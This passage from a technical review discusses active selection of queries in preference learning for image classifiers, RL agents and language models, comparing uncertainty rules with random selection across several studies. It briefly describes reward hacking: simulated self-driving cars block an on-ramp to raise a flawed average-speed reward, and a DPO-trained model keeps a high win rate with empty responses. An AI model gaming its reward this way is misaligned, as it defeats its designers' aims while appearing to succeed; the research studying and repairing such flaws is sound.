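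In *Uncertainty Herding*, Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024) measured the reversal across several image datasets. Two of the rules they compared, entropy and margin, request labels for uncertain images. Margin picks images whose two most probable classes are closest in probability. MaxHerding ignores uncertainty and picks images that best represent the whole pool. UHerding, their own method, combines the two ideas. The table gives the average change in accuracy compared with random selection, in percentage points.

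| Rule | CIFAR-10, small budget | CIFAR-10, large budget | CIFAR-100, small budget | CIFAR-100, large budget | ImageNet, small budget | ImageNet, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −1.8 | +2.2 | −1.7 | −0.6 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| Margin | −0.4 | +2.5 | −0.3 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| MaxHerding | +5.0 | +0.1 | +4.1 | −2.2 | +10.6 | −1.2 |
| UHerding | +5.5 | +3.0 | +5.5 | +2.1 | +11.2 | +2.0 |

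On the two CIFAR sets, margin does slightly worse than random selection with a small budget and better with a large one. MaxHerding starts far ahead but loses its lead as the budget grows. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, both uncertainty rules beat random selection even with a small budget. The networks trained on CIFAR started from random weights, while the ImageNet classifier used features from a network that had already learned from unlabelled images. A good starting representation seems to reduce the cold-start problem, though choosing representative images still helped far more.

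UHerding scores a set S of chosen images by how well it covers the uncertain parts of the pool:

coverage(S) = (1/N) Σₙ U(xₙ) · max over x′ in S of k(xₙ, x′)

Here N is the number of images in the pool, U is the classifier's uncertainty about an image, and k measures the similarity of two images. When labels are few, the method tests the classifier's predictions on some labelled images it held back. If the classifier is overconfident, the method pulls its predictions towards equal probabilities. U is then nearly the same for every image, so only coverage affects which images it selects. As the classifier improves, this correction weakens and differences in uncertainty matter more. The method also narrows its definition of similarity as labels accumulate, so each label covers less of the pool. With both adjustments switched off, the method did slightly worse than MaxHerding on small budgets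 and worse than margin on large ones.

With a gradual change like this, there is no need to know in advance whether a budget is small. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes a procedure, SelectAL, that runs a test on the labelled data and then picks a small-budget or large-budget rule. Bae and colleagues tried to reproduce it and got very inconsistent results about which budget regime they were in. In their own comparison they set the boundaries by hand, so their results show that the best rule changes with the budget but do not predict where it will change in a new task.

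### Thousands of labels and still no gain

A few dozen labels are rarely enough for preference learning in language models. Gleave and Irving's *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* describes one earlier project that used 5,000 comparisons to teach a model a writing style, and another that used just under 100,000 to teach a model to summarise. At five minutes per comparison, 100,000 comparisons would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

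Gleave and Irving tested active selection on human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They used an ensemble of reward models that all started as copies of one pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. Each copy got a new, randomly initialised final layer and its own random sample of the labels, and training then adjusted the whole network. For each label, the system drew 16 comparisons at random and used a selection rule to choose one. One rule picked the comparison with a prediction closest to 50%, and another picked the one with the most ensemble disagreement. A third, Thompson sampling, picked a random ensemble member and followed its highest predicted reward. Over five runs, none of the three rules significantly outperformed random selection with either 1,024 or 4,096 labels.

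The 50% rule favors pairs whose labels are close to random. The dataset must contain many of these, because even a reward model trained on the full set of more than 90,000 comparisons agreed with the annotators on only about 62% of test comparisons. Ensemble disagreement is meant to avoid such pairs, so its failure needs another explanation.

Gleave and Irving replaced the annotators with a reward model trained on all the labels, so they knew the exact probability of each answer and could compare an ensemble's disagreement on a pair with its actual error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and only 0.36 for an ensemble of 42, which means that disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in error even in the larger ensemble. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. Answers given a 70% chance came up about 70% of the time. Good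 overall calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that disagreement will identify the right queries.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. If so, pretraining reduces N, the number of labels the reward model needs, by keeping every member close to a good starting point, but this also stops the members from disagreeing where they should, which raises n₀. The estimates were still poor after far more labels than the 50 Clarke had in mind. Gleave and Irving did not train an ensemble from several different pretrained models, so their explanation remains untested.

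Their setup may also have understated the benefits of active selection. Every comparison came from an existing collection, and new pairs of summaries might have been more informative. Active selection also picked the best of 16 random comparisons, which may not be much better than a typical one.

### Random selection in online DPO

By 2026, the models were larger and the training method had changed, but random selection was still hard to beat. Oh and colleagues used four language models with roughly 1.7 to 7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B). They first trained each model on good example responses, then used online DPO to train it on harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction-following. At each step the model wrote several responses to each prompt, a selection rule picked pairs of them, and an automatic judge labelled the pairs.

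The judges included DeBERTa, a weak reward model, Skywork, a stronger one, and Beaver, one trained for safety. Some experiments used models from the GPT-5 family instead. The main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's response to one from the same model before DPO. Oh and colleagues also tested each model on seven standard benchmarks to check whether it had lost general ability.

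The reported results cover 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three runs of each selection rule. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations and active selection in 10. Many of the gaps are within the variation between runs, but some are large. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 85% on harmlessness with random selection and 66% with active selection, and the runs varied by only about one percentage point. With GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B reached 55% on instruction-following with random selection and 49% with active selection, which is no better than before DPO.

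A cycle of querying and updating took 9 seconds with random selection and 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long. This slowdown matters more when labels are automatic and take little time to produce. With human annotators, even a modest saving in labels could make up for it, because the extra 172 seconds is less than the five minutes that Gleave and Irving allowed for a single human comparison. The stronger objection to active selection is that it did not consistently save labels.

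Oh and colleagues found one apparent benefit of active selection. On harmlessness, Gemma-2B with random selection lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on the benchmarks when Beaver was the judge and 12.4 points when DeBERTa was. With active selection, it lost almost nothing under either judge. But the standard deviations for random selection were 15.9 and 14.1 points, larger than the average losses. With Beaver, a loss of about 30 points in one of the three runs, and little or none in the other two, could produce these figures.

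The collapses also show that a model can have a high win rate even when its responses are useless. In one run of Gemma-2B with Beaver as the judge, the responses grew shorter until, after 500 steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty and the win rate was above 70%.

Active selection did not reliably prevent such collapses in other settings. The average benchmark loss exceeded 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. One of the six was Llama-3.2-3B on harmlessness, so the problem was not confined to Gemma. On instruction-following, Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa as the judge collapsed under active selection but not under random selection. If most of these averages reflect one or two bad runs, the difference between six and three is weak evidence that active selection makes training more stable.

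Oh and colleagues leave open what happens with models above 70 billion parameters. They also did not try selection rules that look for diverse or representative pairs, the kind of rule that did best when few images were labeled.

### Is this the same failure as in CartPole?

The outcome is similar, but a cold start is a poor explanation for it. Each run made 625 updates on batches of 64 pairs. Even if each pair was used in four updates, a run had 10,000 labels, compared with about 30 in CartPole. The runs also used no ensemble, so unreliable ensemble disagreement can't explain the result. Oh and colleagues attribute it to strong pretraining and rich on-policy responses, which could make most pairs about equally informative. In that case, no selection rule can gain much, however good its uncertainty estimates are.

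Neither explanation accounts for the cases where active selection did much worse than random selection. Useless scores should lead to roughly random choices, and equally informative pairs should produce a tie. Such poor results suggest that the rule systematically favoured the wrong pairs.

The likely cause is the rule's second stage, which favours pairs with large gaps in implied reward. DPO derives this reward from how much more likely a response has become since training began. At the first update, every gap is therefore zero, and the second stage has no basis for ranking pairs. Later, it favours pairs for which the model already predicts the judge's choice with confidence, and these usually teach the model little. The size of the update from a pair is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. If the model gave that choice a probability of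 0.95, the factor is 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a pair the model considered even.

Training mostly on such pairs would change the model less. That would explain both the lower win rates and the smaller losses of general ability, since a model that changes less is less likely to collapse. The harmlessness results with GPT-5-mini fit this pattern, with active selection giving a lower win rate and a better benchmark score for all three models tested. This explanation remains a conjecture, because Oh and colleagues did not test it and a wrong prediction at 0.95 would produce a very large update.

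Whether a large predicted gap in quality is a bad sign depends on which model predicts it. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) proposes two rules that favour large predicted gaps, and its system matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels.

Studies can use the same method name but select different pairs. Oh and colleagues adapted their two-stage rule from a 2024 method by William Muldrew and colleagues. *CoAct* (2026) uses that 2024 method as a baseline, but describes the method's preference score as selecting the pairs on which the model is least certain. The two studies therefore rank pairs in opposite orders, so a failure of one version is weak evidence about the other.

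### How to avoid a cold start

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, did beat random selection on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the source of two of the three tasks that Oh and colleagues used. They used a frozen pretrained language model, Gemma 2, to turn each response into a list of numbers. Their reward model was a weighted sum of those numbers, so training only had to find the weights.

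Such a simple reward model needs no ensemble. A standard formula gives a confidence interval for the predicted reward gap of any pair, and the interval is wide if earlier queries did not cover similar pairs. Zhao and Jun's rule picks the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty:

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − size of the predicted gap

Suppose pair A has a predicted gap of 3 and a half-width of 2.5, pair B has 0.2 and 1, and pair C has 0.1 and 0.15. A rule based only on interval width picks A, even though A's interval runs from 0.5 to 5.5 and the winner is already clear. A rule based only on the smallest predicted gap picks C, where there is little left to learn. Zhao and Jun's rule picks B, because its remaining uncertainty (half-width minus gap) is 0.8, compared with −0.5 for A and 0.05 for C.

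They also show how many labels this can save in theory. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, all with a reward gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap ε. The number of labels needed to find a pair's winner is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its gap. A rule based only on width spreads its labels almost evenly over the pairs, so it needs about d/ε² labels, about as many as random selection. The new rule needs only about d + 1/ε², because it stops requesting labels for each pair once the winner is clear. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

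In the experiments on real preferences, Zhao and Jun requested labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. The system consistently predicted held-out preferences more accurately with their rule than with random selection or four other active rules. Picking close calls did poorly at first and caught up later. D-optimal design, which spreads queries to cover as many kinds of pair as possible, did well at first and then stalled. Hacohen and colleagues found the same reversal with images. The new rule did well throughout because it combines the two approaches, much as UHerding does.

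A rule that picks only close calls can do worse than random selection even with many labels. In an artificial problem with 100 pairs, Zhao and Jun made 40 of them close calls that all depended on nearly the same feature. The close-call rule used its labels on those 40, which revealed little about the rest. Zhao and Jun counted a pair as settled when its interval excluded zero, and after 20,000 labels the close-call rule had settled far fewer pairs than any other method, including random selection. This measure favours Zhao and Jun's own rule, which is designed to settle pairs, but that does not explain why the close-call rule did worse than random selection.

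Zhao and Jun's success on real preferences is compatible with the failure in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. Both studies started from a pretrained language model, but Gleave and Irving retrained whole networks and had to estimate uncertainty from disagreement between near-copies. Zhao and Jun's reward model gave usable uncertainty estimates from the start. In the rough calculation above, it had a much smaller n₀, so active selection could help even when N was modest. The drawback is that their reward model can use only what the frozen network already represents. Zhao and Jun also did not train a language model on the learned reward, so their experiments do not show that active selection would have won in the setting Oh and colleagues studied.

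Another way to avoid a cold start is to use an existing reward model. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, had a language model write several responses to each prompt and used a trained reward model to predict which response in each pair would be preferred. They kept the prompts on which these predictions varied most. The variance is zero when every pair is predicted to be even and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when every prediction is certain.

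They compared DPO on the half of the prompts with the highest variance against DPO on a random half, using two language models (7 and 8 billion parameters) and two prompt sets. The high-variance half did as well or better on all three measures, with gains of 0 to 3.4 percentage points. Reward models with only 1 billion parameters also worked for choosing prompts, though the comparison there was with a rival selection rule, not random selection.

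Guo and colleagues then used human labels, and found that training on the top 10% of prompts produced a better model than training on the full dataset, with a win rate of 37.0% against 36.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of responses to instructions. They did not train on a random 10%, which might also have come close, because the model trained on the full dataset had stopped improving about two-thirds of the way through. The 10% also excludes the preference labels used to train the borrowed reward model. A team starting on a task with no existing reward model would have to collect those labels first, and would face the cold start while doing so.

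## What happens when informative behaviour is rare?

If the pool contains no informative pair, even a perfect acquisition function doesn't help. No toy experiment produced this failure, so evidence of it has to come from larger environments.

### Two ways to miss a rare clip

An annotator can see rare behaviour only if the agent produces it and the random draw that fills the pool then includes it. For this reason, Clarke calls exploration a doubly hard problem in preference learning.

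A random draw of pairs can easily miss a rare clip because n clips make about n²/2 pairs. Suppose the agent has stored 1,000 clips of its behaviour and only one shows it reaching the goal. That clip appears in 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs, or 0.2%, so a pool of 50 random pairs has only a 9.5% chance of including it.

More generally, suppose a fraction p of all clips are informative, and a pair is informative if it contains at least one of them. A random pair is then informative with probability 1 − (1 − p)². A pool of M pairs holds 2M clips, so it contains at least one informative pair with probability

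1 − (1 − p)^(2M)

| Informative clips | Informative pairs | Chance that a pool of 50 pairs contains one | Pool needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | over 99.9% | 15 pairs |
| 1% | 1.99% | 63% | 150 pairs |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 1,500 pairs |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 1% | 15,000 pairs |

An untrained agent in the lava gridworld matches the 1% row. If it had reached the goal 100 times less often, about 99 in 100 pools would have contained no clip of it doing so.

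A larger pool takes more computation to score. A pool of 15,000 pairs holds 30,000 clips, and at 25 steps per clip, the length Christiano and colleagues used for Atari, the reward model has to score 750,000 steps. That is only 1.5% of the 50 million steps their reward model had to score anyway during training. But the scores go out of date whenever the reward model learns from a new label, and rescoring the pool after each of 5,500 labels would mean scoring about 4 billion steps, over 80 times as many as in training. A designer with limited computation may therefore have to choose between using a large pool and picking queries one at a time.

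Comparing every pair of clips takes less computation than the number of pairs suggests. Under Bradley-Terry, a prediction depends only on the total reward of each clip, so each network has to score each clip only once. Comparing all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 clips therefore takes 1,000 clip evaluations per network and some simple arithmetic. Clarke suggested two other shortcuts but did not test them. One pairs every clip with the same reference clip, which leaves only one candidate pair per clip. The other replaces the Elo-style reward model with TrueSkill, a rating system that tracks how uncertain each rating is.

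More computation cannot help if the agent never produced the informative behaviour. If 0.01% of clips are informative, a store of 1,000 clips has about a 90% chance of containing none, and scoring every possible pair is then useless. A larger pool contains more pairs with mistakenly high scores, so it helps only if the uncertainty estimates can distinguish those pairs from the informative ones.

Neither Clarke nor Christiano and colleagues tried more than ten candidates per query, so it is unclear how many of the failures they found would have been prevented by a larger pool.

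### Enduro and the choice of agent

The Atari driving game Enduro is the clearest example of rare behaviour in a complex environment. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents with A3C, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. A3C learned Enduro poorly even from the true reward, because an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car. It also did poorly when a program labelled the clips, scoring 0 with either 3,300 or 5,500 labels in a comparison by Ibarz and colleagues.

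With human labels, the agent did better than A3C trained on the true reward, although this was a single run. Annotators were instructed to pick the clip in which better things happened, with good play described as passing many cars and not being passed. In practice, they also rewarded any progress towards passing a car.

Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows the agent passing a car and one in ten shows it closing in on one. If only passes count as informative, a pool of 50 pairs has a 9.5% chance of containing an informative pair. If closing in also counts, almost every pool contains one. Annotators who reward progress can thus make informative pairs more common before the agent's behaviour changes, and their labels then train it to get closer to other cars.

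The problem also went away when Ibarz and colleagues replaced A3C with a version of DQN. Their agent scored 1,400 with 3,400 program-generated labels and 1,600 with 6,800. They also selected queries at random and used one reward model instead of three, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm. But A3C had struggled even when trained on the true reward, which requires no queries, so poor exploration is the most likely reason for its score of 0.

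Informative behaviour can therefore be rare for one agent and common for another in the same game, and it can become common during training. Ibarz and colleagues note that a car in Enduro earns points continuously, at a rate that depends on its speed, so once an agent drives fast, most of its clips differ in score. A designer cannot tell from the environment alone whether a pool will contain informative pairs.

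Human labels do not always fix poor exploration. Ibarz and colleagues found that annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. These labels created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore.

### Demonstrations

If the agent cannot find the right behaviour, a person can demonstrate it. For each of nine Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues used three to nine episodes played by an expert game tester. They first trained the agent to imitate this play, and then used preferences to improve on the imitation.

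Three of the games were chosen because they are hard to explore. In two of them, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from preferences alone, even with 6,800 labels. In the third, Hero, extra labels did not help without demonstrations. Demonstrations greatly improved the agent's performance in all three games and in Q\*bert, where an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement.

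Demonstrations can also provide labels without an annotator. Ibarz and colleagues paired each clip of the agent's early behaviour chosen for labelling with a random clip of human play, and recorded the human clip as better. Each of the first 500 labels compared two clips, so this added 1,000 more labels. These pairs bypass both filters, because the agent doesn't have to produce the rare behaviour and the pool doesn't have to contain it. They improved results in all three hard-to-explore games.

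With demonstrations and automatic labels, the agent scored about 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge (the human player averaged about 33,000), about 35,000 in Hero (human average about 71,000) and about 52,000 in Private Eye (human average about 72,000). Demonstrations got the agent started but did not bring it up to human level.

Demonstrations can also hold an agent back. In Enduro, the human player averaged 641 points, far below the 1,600 that the agent reached on its own. With demonstrations and automatic labels, the agent scored only 1,200. The training method keeps pulling the agent towards the human's choices, which is a disadvantage once the agent plays better than the human.

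This remedy works in complex environments, but it addresses preference learning as a whole. Ibarz and colleagues always picked clips at random, so their results do not show whether active selection would beat random selection once the agent has seen demonstrations.

### Exploring to find better questions

For many tasks nobody can provide a demonstration, and the agent has to find varied behaviour itself. In *PEBBLE* (2021), Lee, Smith and Abbeel had simulated robots explore for 10,000 steps before asking for any labels. During this phase, the agent earned a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

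exploration reward = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among past states)

A state far from all earlier ones earns a high reward, so the agent visits more varied states and the first queries show a wider range of behaviour. On a task where a four-legged robot learns to walk, this exploration phase sped up learning and improved the final result, averaged over ten runs with 1,400 labels each. It also helped on two of three walking and running tasks when Lee and colleagues added it to their reimplementation of Christiano and colleagues' method.

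Lee and colleagues also found that choosing queries by ensemble disagreement or entropy beat random selection on the four-legged robot, but not on two simpler robots, Walker and Cheetah. This pattern fits Clarke's rule that active selection helps only when the task is hard enough and the pool contains informative pairs. However, the agents explored beforehand under all three selection rules, so the comparison does not show that exploration gave active selection its advantage.

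The weakness of this kind of exploration is that an unfamiliar state may be irrelevant to the task. A robot can lie on its back with its legs in thousands of unfamiliar positions, and comparing two of them teaches the reward model little about walking. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead sent the agent to places where the reward models disagreed. Their method, RUNE, adds a bonus to the learned reward:

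training reward = mean of the ensemble's predictions + β × their standard deviation

Suppose three reward models all predict 0.5 for one action but predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for another. The mean is 0.5 for both, but the second action has a standard deviation of 0.33 and earns a bonus. The agent therefore tries it more often, and clips of it become available for queries. Liang and colleagues started β, the weight on the standard deviation, at 0.05 and let it shrink during training. Their predictions lie between −1 and 1, so the bonus is always below 0.05 per step and mostly matters when actions have similar predicted rewards.

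Tests of RUNE used simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or closing a window, with 500 to 20,000 labels generated by a program. RUNE raised the average success rate in 12 of 14 combinations of task and label budget. With 500 labels, for example, the success rate for closing a window rose from 86% to 99%. In the other two combinations, the robot already succeeded every time without RUNE.

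The gains in individual tasks are less certain. Each average covers only five runs, and in two of the comparisons the success rate rose to 100% from 80%, where the standard deviation was 40 points. Four perfect runs and one complete failure would give exactly that lower average and standard deviation, so the whole gain could come from one failed run. Liang and colleagues also tuned how fast the bonus shrinks and reported the best setting. The consistent direction of the gains across tasks is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

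RUNE gives the agent a bonus for visiting states where the reward models disagree, but models that were never trained on a behaviour may all make the same wrong prediction about it. The bonus is then zero, so it doesn't lead the agent to the behaviour the models need to be trained on. Exploration based on unfamiliar states avoids this problem because it doesn't use the reward models.

These robot tasks also don't severely test what happens when informative behaviour is rare. Their true rewards rise gradually as the robot moves faster or gets closer to its target, so most pairs of clips differ at least slightly in reward and a program can pick the better one. In Montezuma's Revenge, most early clips earn no reward. PEBBLE and RUNE show that better exploration makes labels more useful in complex environments, but they don't show that it would be enough in a game like this.

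### Asking about behaviour that never happened

Another way past both filters is to invent the behaviour. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST that first learns a model of how the environment works and then uses it to compose imaginary episodes for the annotator to judge. It searches for the episode τ that maximises

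J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J is an acquisition function, p is the episode's probability under the learned model, and λ sets how realistic the episode must be. ReQueST uses four versions of J, which respectively favour episodes with high ensemble disagreement, high predicted reward, low predicted reward or unfamiliar states. The annotator marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral instead of comparing two clips, though Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could also work.

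The first test of ReQueST was a navigation task with a goal in one corner of a square and a trap near the opposite corner. The agent trained from a starting point close to the goal, where it almost never met the trap, and was then tested from the trap's corner. Methods that used feedback only on real behaviour never detected the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. The task is a toy, but it isolates the failure, because no way of ranking real clips could have revealed the trap.

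In Car Racing, a video game in which the agent sees only images, ReQueST also did better than the methods based on real behaviour. Those methods produced repetitive queries that seldom showed the car leaving the road.

Reddy and colleagues then let random selection use the learned model too, so that both methods could ask about imaginary behaviour. The studies of demonstrations and RUNE lack this comparison. ReQueST still learned faster in the navigation task and reached a much higher true reward in Car Racing. This is good evidence that active selection can help once rare behaviour is available to ask about, though a program gave all the answers and each result averages only three runs.

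ReQueST's learned model can generate realistic episodes only of things covered by its training data, so someone still has to collect varied behaviour to train it. In a test on handwritten digits, Reddy and colleagues trained the model on all ten digits even though the training environment showed only five, which allowed ReQueST to generate examples of the missing ones. A model trained without examples of one car passing another would have trouble generating a convincing one. In Car Racing, the best results came from the strictest setting for realism, so freely invented episodes may be of little use in complicated environments.

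Queries can also use recorded behaviour instead of imaginary behaviour. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, draw their queries from an existing dataset of related tasks in the same environment. The agent then doesn't have to produce the behaviour during training, which matters if trying it on a real robot would be dangerous. But the dataset must already contain the rare behaviour.

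### Letting a flawed reward find the rare cases

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives another reason why uncertainty-based querying is hard to scale. The methods with mathematical guarantees track every policy that could still be the best given the labels so far, and compare the two that differ most in ways the labels have not settled. This works when there are few states and actions. With a neural-network reward model and a large environment, nobody can list those policies or find that pair, so designers use rough estimates of uncertainty instead, with mixed results.

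Their own method does not need an uncertainty estimate in practice. A person writes a rough reward, and an agent trains on it. The annotator then compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. A network learns a correction from the answers, and the agent trains again on the sum:

repaired reward = rough reward + learned correction

The training loss keeps the correction small when the rough reward already ranks a pair correctly. When the ranking is wrong, the loss favours lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising the reward for the better one.

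With this approach, a flaw in the reward that random behaviour would almost never reveal can appear in every episode, because an agent that maximises the flawed reward seeks out the states where it is too high. In one traffic simulation, the rough reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramp so that other vehicles couldn't merge and slow the traffic down. Comparing this behaviour with ordinary driving exposes the mistake at once, without a large pool.

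Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and a gridworld, using labels from a program and three runs per method. The method matched or beat every alternative in all four, including a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that selects queries by ensemble disagreement. A more similar method also repairs the rough reward, but selects uncertain pairs from the current agent's behaviour. Even with the same training loss, it needed more labels in every environment except traffic control. Choosing where the behaviour came from therefore mattered more than picking the most uncertain pairs from a single agent.

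Reward repair should work best when the rough reward gives too much credit. If it gives no credit for something good, such as passing a car in Enduro, the agent may never do it, and the annotator will see it only if the reference policy does it. The reference policy may explain why the method also worked for insulin dosing, where the rough reward penalised good treatment for its cost. That policy imitated experts, so it could show the annotator good treatment. But the method also did at least as well as the alternatives with a randomly initialised reference policy, so expert behaviour cannot be the whole explanation.

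### Rare harmful responses in language models

Much of this problem doesn't arise for language models when the aim is to improve their typical responses. An Atari agent may need hundreds of skilful actions to reach a rare situation, whereas a language model can start from any prompt and write many different responses to it, so most pairs of responses differ in some useful way. This fits Oh and colleagues' explanation of why random selection did so well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the gains from uncertainty-based methods in language models as modest.

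The same problem arises when the aim is to remove a rare harmful behaviour. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in one response out of 10,000. A pool of 50 pairs then has about a 1% chance of containing such a response. If the annotator labels 10,000 random pairs, about two of the 20,000 responses will be dangerous. If the rate were one in a million, a pool would need about 1.5 million pairs to have a 95% chance of containing a dangerous response.

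The usual measures of success would not reveal the difference, because fixing a fault in one response out of 10,000 changes a win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Oh and colleagues measured win rates when they trained models to be harmless, so their results are weak evidence about whether random selection is good enough for rare harms.

Collecting more responses helps only if the prompts elicit the fault. A model may behave well on almost every prompt but give dangerous instructions every time on a few unusual ones, and more responses to ordinary prompts would never reveal this. Even on the unusual prompts, both responses in a pair may be equally dangerous, so comparing them would not teach the reward model that a refusal is better. A response from a different model or a person could supply the missing contrast, as the reference policy does in reward repair.

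Developers already search for prompts that make a model misbehave, which is known as red-teaming. This resembles the part of ReQueST that looks for episodes with low predicted reward, and it could add examples to the pool that ordinary prompts would almost never produce. Active selection might then save many labels, because most of the other candidates would be harmless. But this would only work if the reward model were uncertain about the harmful responses, and a model that has not been trained on a particular kind of harm may confidently rate it as helpful.

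## Do large batches and poor uncertainty estimates still cause failure?

Some of the failures Clarke suspected come from a designer's choices about how many queries to pick at once, whether to retrain the reward model from scratch, and which acquisition function and uncertainty estimate to use. On one simulated robot, active selection beat random selection with batches of up to 200 queries and no retraining, even though these failures might seem the most likely to carry over, because a designer can make the same bad choice in any environment. The choice of uncertainty estimate has mattered more.

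### Why good queries can make a bad batch

An acquisition function such as BALD scores each query as if it were the only one. Suppose four reward models for a walking robot differ only in whether they reward or penalise speed and smoothness, and each has a different combination. The pool has two pairs of clips that differ only in speed, and for each pair the models give a probability of 0.95 or 0.05 that the first clip is preferred. It also has one pair that differs only in smoothness, for which they give 0.9 or 0.1.

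| Batch of two queries | Sum of BALD scores (nats) | Information in the two answers together (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and speed | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Speed and smoothness | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A rule that takes the two highest scores picks both speed pairs. The second answer mostly confirms the first and adds only 0.12 nats, whereas an answer about smoothness would have added 0.37. The problem gets worse as the batch grows, because even ten speed pairs all address the same yes-or-no question.

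### Two ways to avoid redundant queries

BatchBALD, the method of Kirsch and colleagues, scores the whole batch at once:

score = H[y₁, …, y_b | D] − E_θ Σ H[yᵢ | θ]

The first term is the entropy of all b answers taken together. It is low when some answers would predict others, so near-duplicate queries add little to the score. Checking every possible batch would take too long, so the method adds one query at a time, choosing whichever raises the score most. If the scores are computed exactly, the resulting batch scores at least 63% as high as the best possible batch of that size.

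BatchBALD is hard to use with the large batches and small ensembles common in reward learning. The number of possible sets of answers doubles with each query, from 1,024 for ten queries to about 10⁶⁰ for 200, so large batches need approximations. Small ensembles limit the score because answers can at most identify which reward model is right. With three models, the score cannot exceed ln 3, or 1.1 nats. A few well-chosen queries can nearly reach that limit, and the choice of the rest is then almost arbitrary.

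*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Erdem Biyik and Dorsa Sadigh, 2018) uses methods that need less computation. They first collect the highest-scoring queries, then remove those that are too similar. One method groups the queries into clusters and keeps the most central query in each. Another repeatedly finds the two most similar queries and drops the one with the lower score.

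These methods need a good measure of similarity. Biyik and Sadigh used reward models that were weighted sums of chosen features, such as a car's speed or its distance from other cars. In such a model, two queries with the same differences in features always have the same predicted answer. If the model is instead a neural network that takes raw joint positions as input, two queries with the same differences in those positions can have different predicted answers.

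### A benchmark with imperfect annotators

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for testing choices like these on simulated robots. Three of the four had developed PEBBLE, the method that has robots explore before the first query. The benchmark has two walking tasks, Walker and Quadruped, and two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. Programs answer the queries, but most of them have a deliberate flaw that imitates a human one:

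| Annotator | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stoc | Chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so close calls often go the wrong way |
| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Discards a pair if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the clips' rewards are close |
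| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

Myopic multiplies the reward by 0.9 for every step before the end, so the second half of a 50-step clip gets 93% of the weight. The thresholds for Skip and Equal rise as the agent improves:

threshold = 0.1 × (clip length / episode length) × average return

If an agent averages 500 points over a 1,000-step episode, a typical 50-step clip earns 25 points. Equal then labels two clips as tied when their scores differ by less than 2.5 points.

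Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method ten times in each condition. They scored the walking robots by their returns divided by those of an agent trained on the true reward, and the robot arms by success rate. PEBBLE did better in most conditions, but both methods often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake, the two annotators that can give wrong answers at random.

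### Batches of 200 on a four-legged robot

Lee and colleagues compared six selection rules using PEBBLE, and they did so only on Quadruped, where a four-legged robot learns to walk. The supplement has no such comparison for the other three tasks. Besides random selection, the rules were:

- ensemble disagreement among three reward models
- the entropy of a single model's prediction
- coverage, which spreads the queries out across the pool
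- disagreement followed by coverage
- entropy followed by coverage

Disagreement and entropy did best. Coverage did not beat random selection and made choosing queries slower. Adding it to either disagreement or entropy made the results worse.

The failure of active selection in CartPole did not carry over to Quadruped, even with batches 10 to 20 times as large. Clarke had seen BALD perform poorly in CartPole with batches of ten. In Quadruped, the system picked 200 queries at a time with a budget of 2,000 labels, and 100 at a time with a budget of 1,000.

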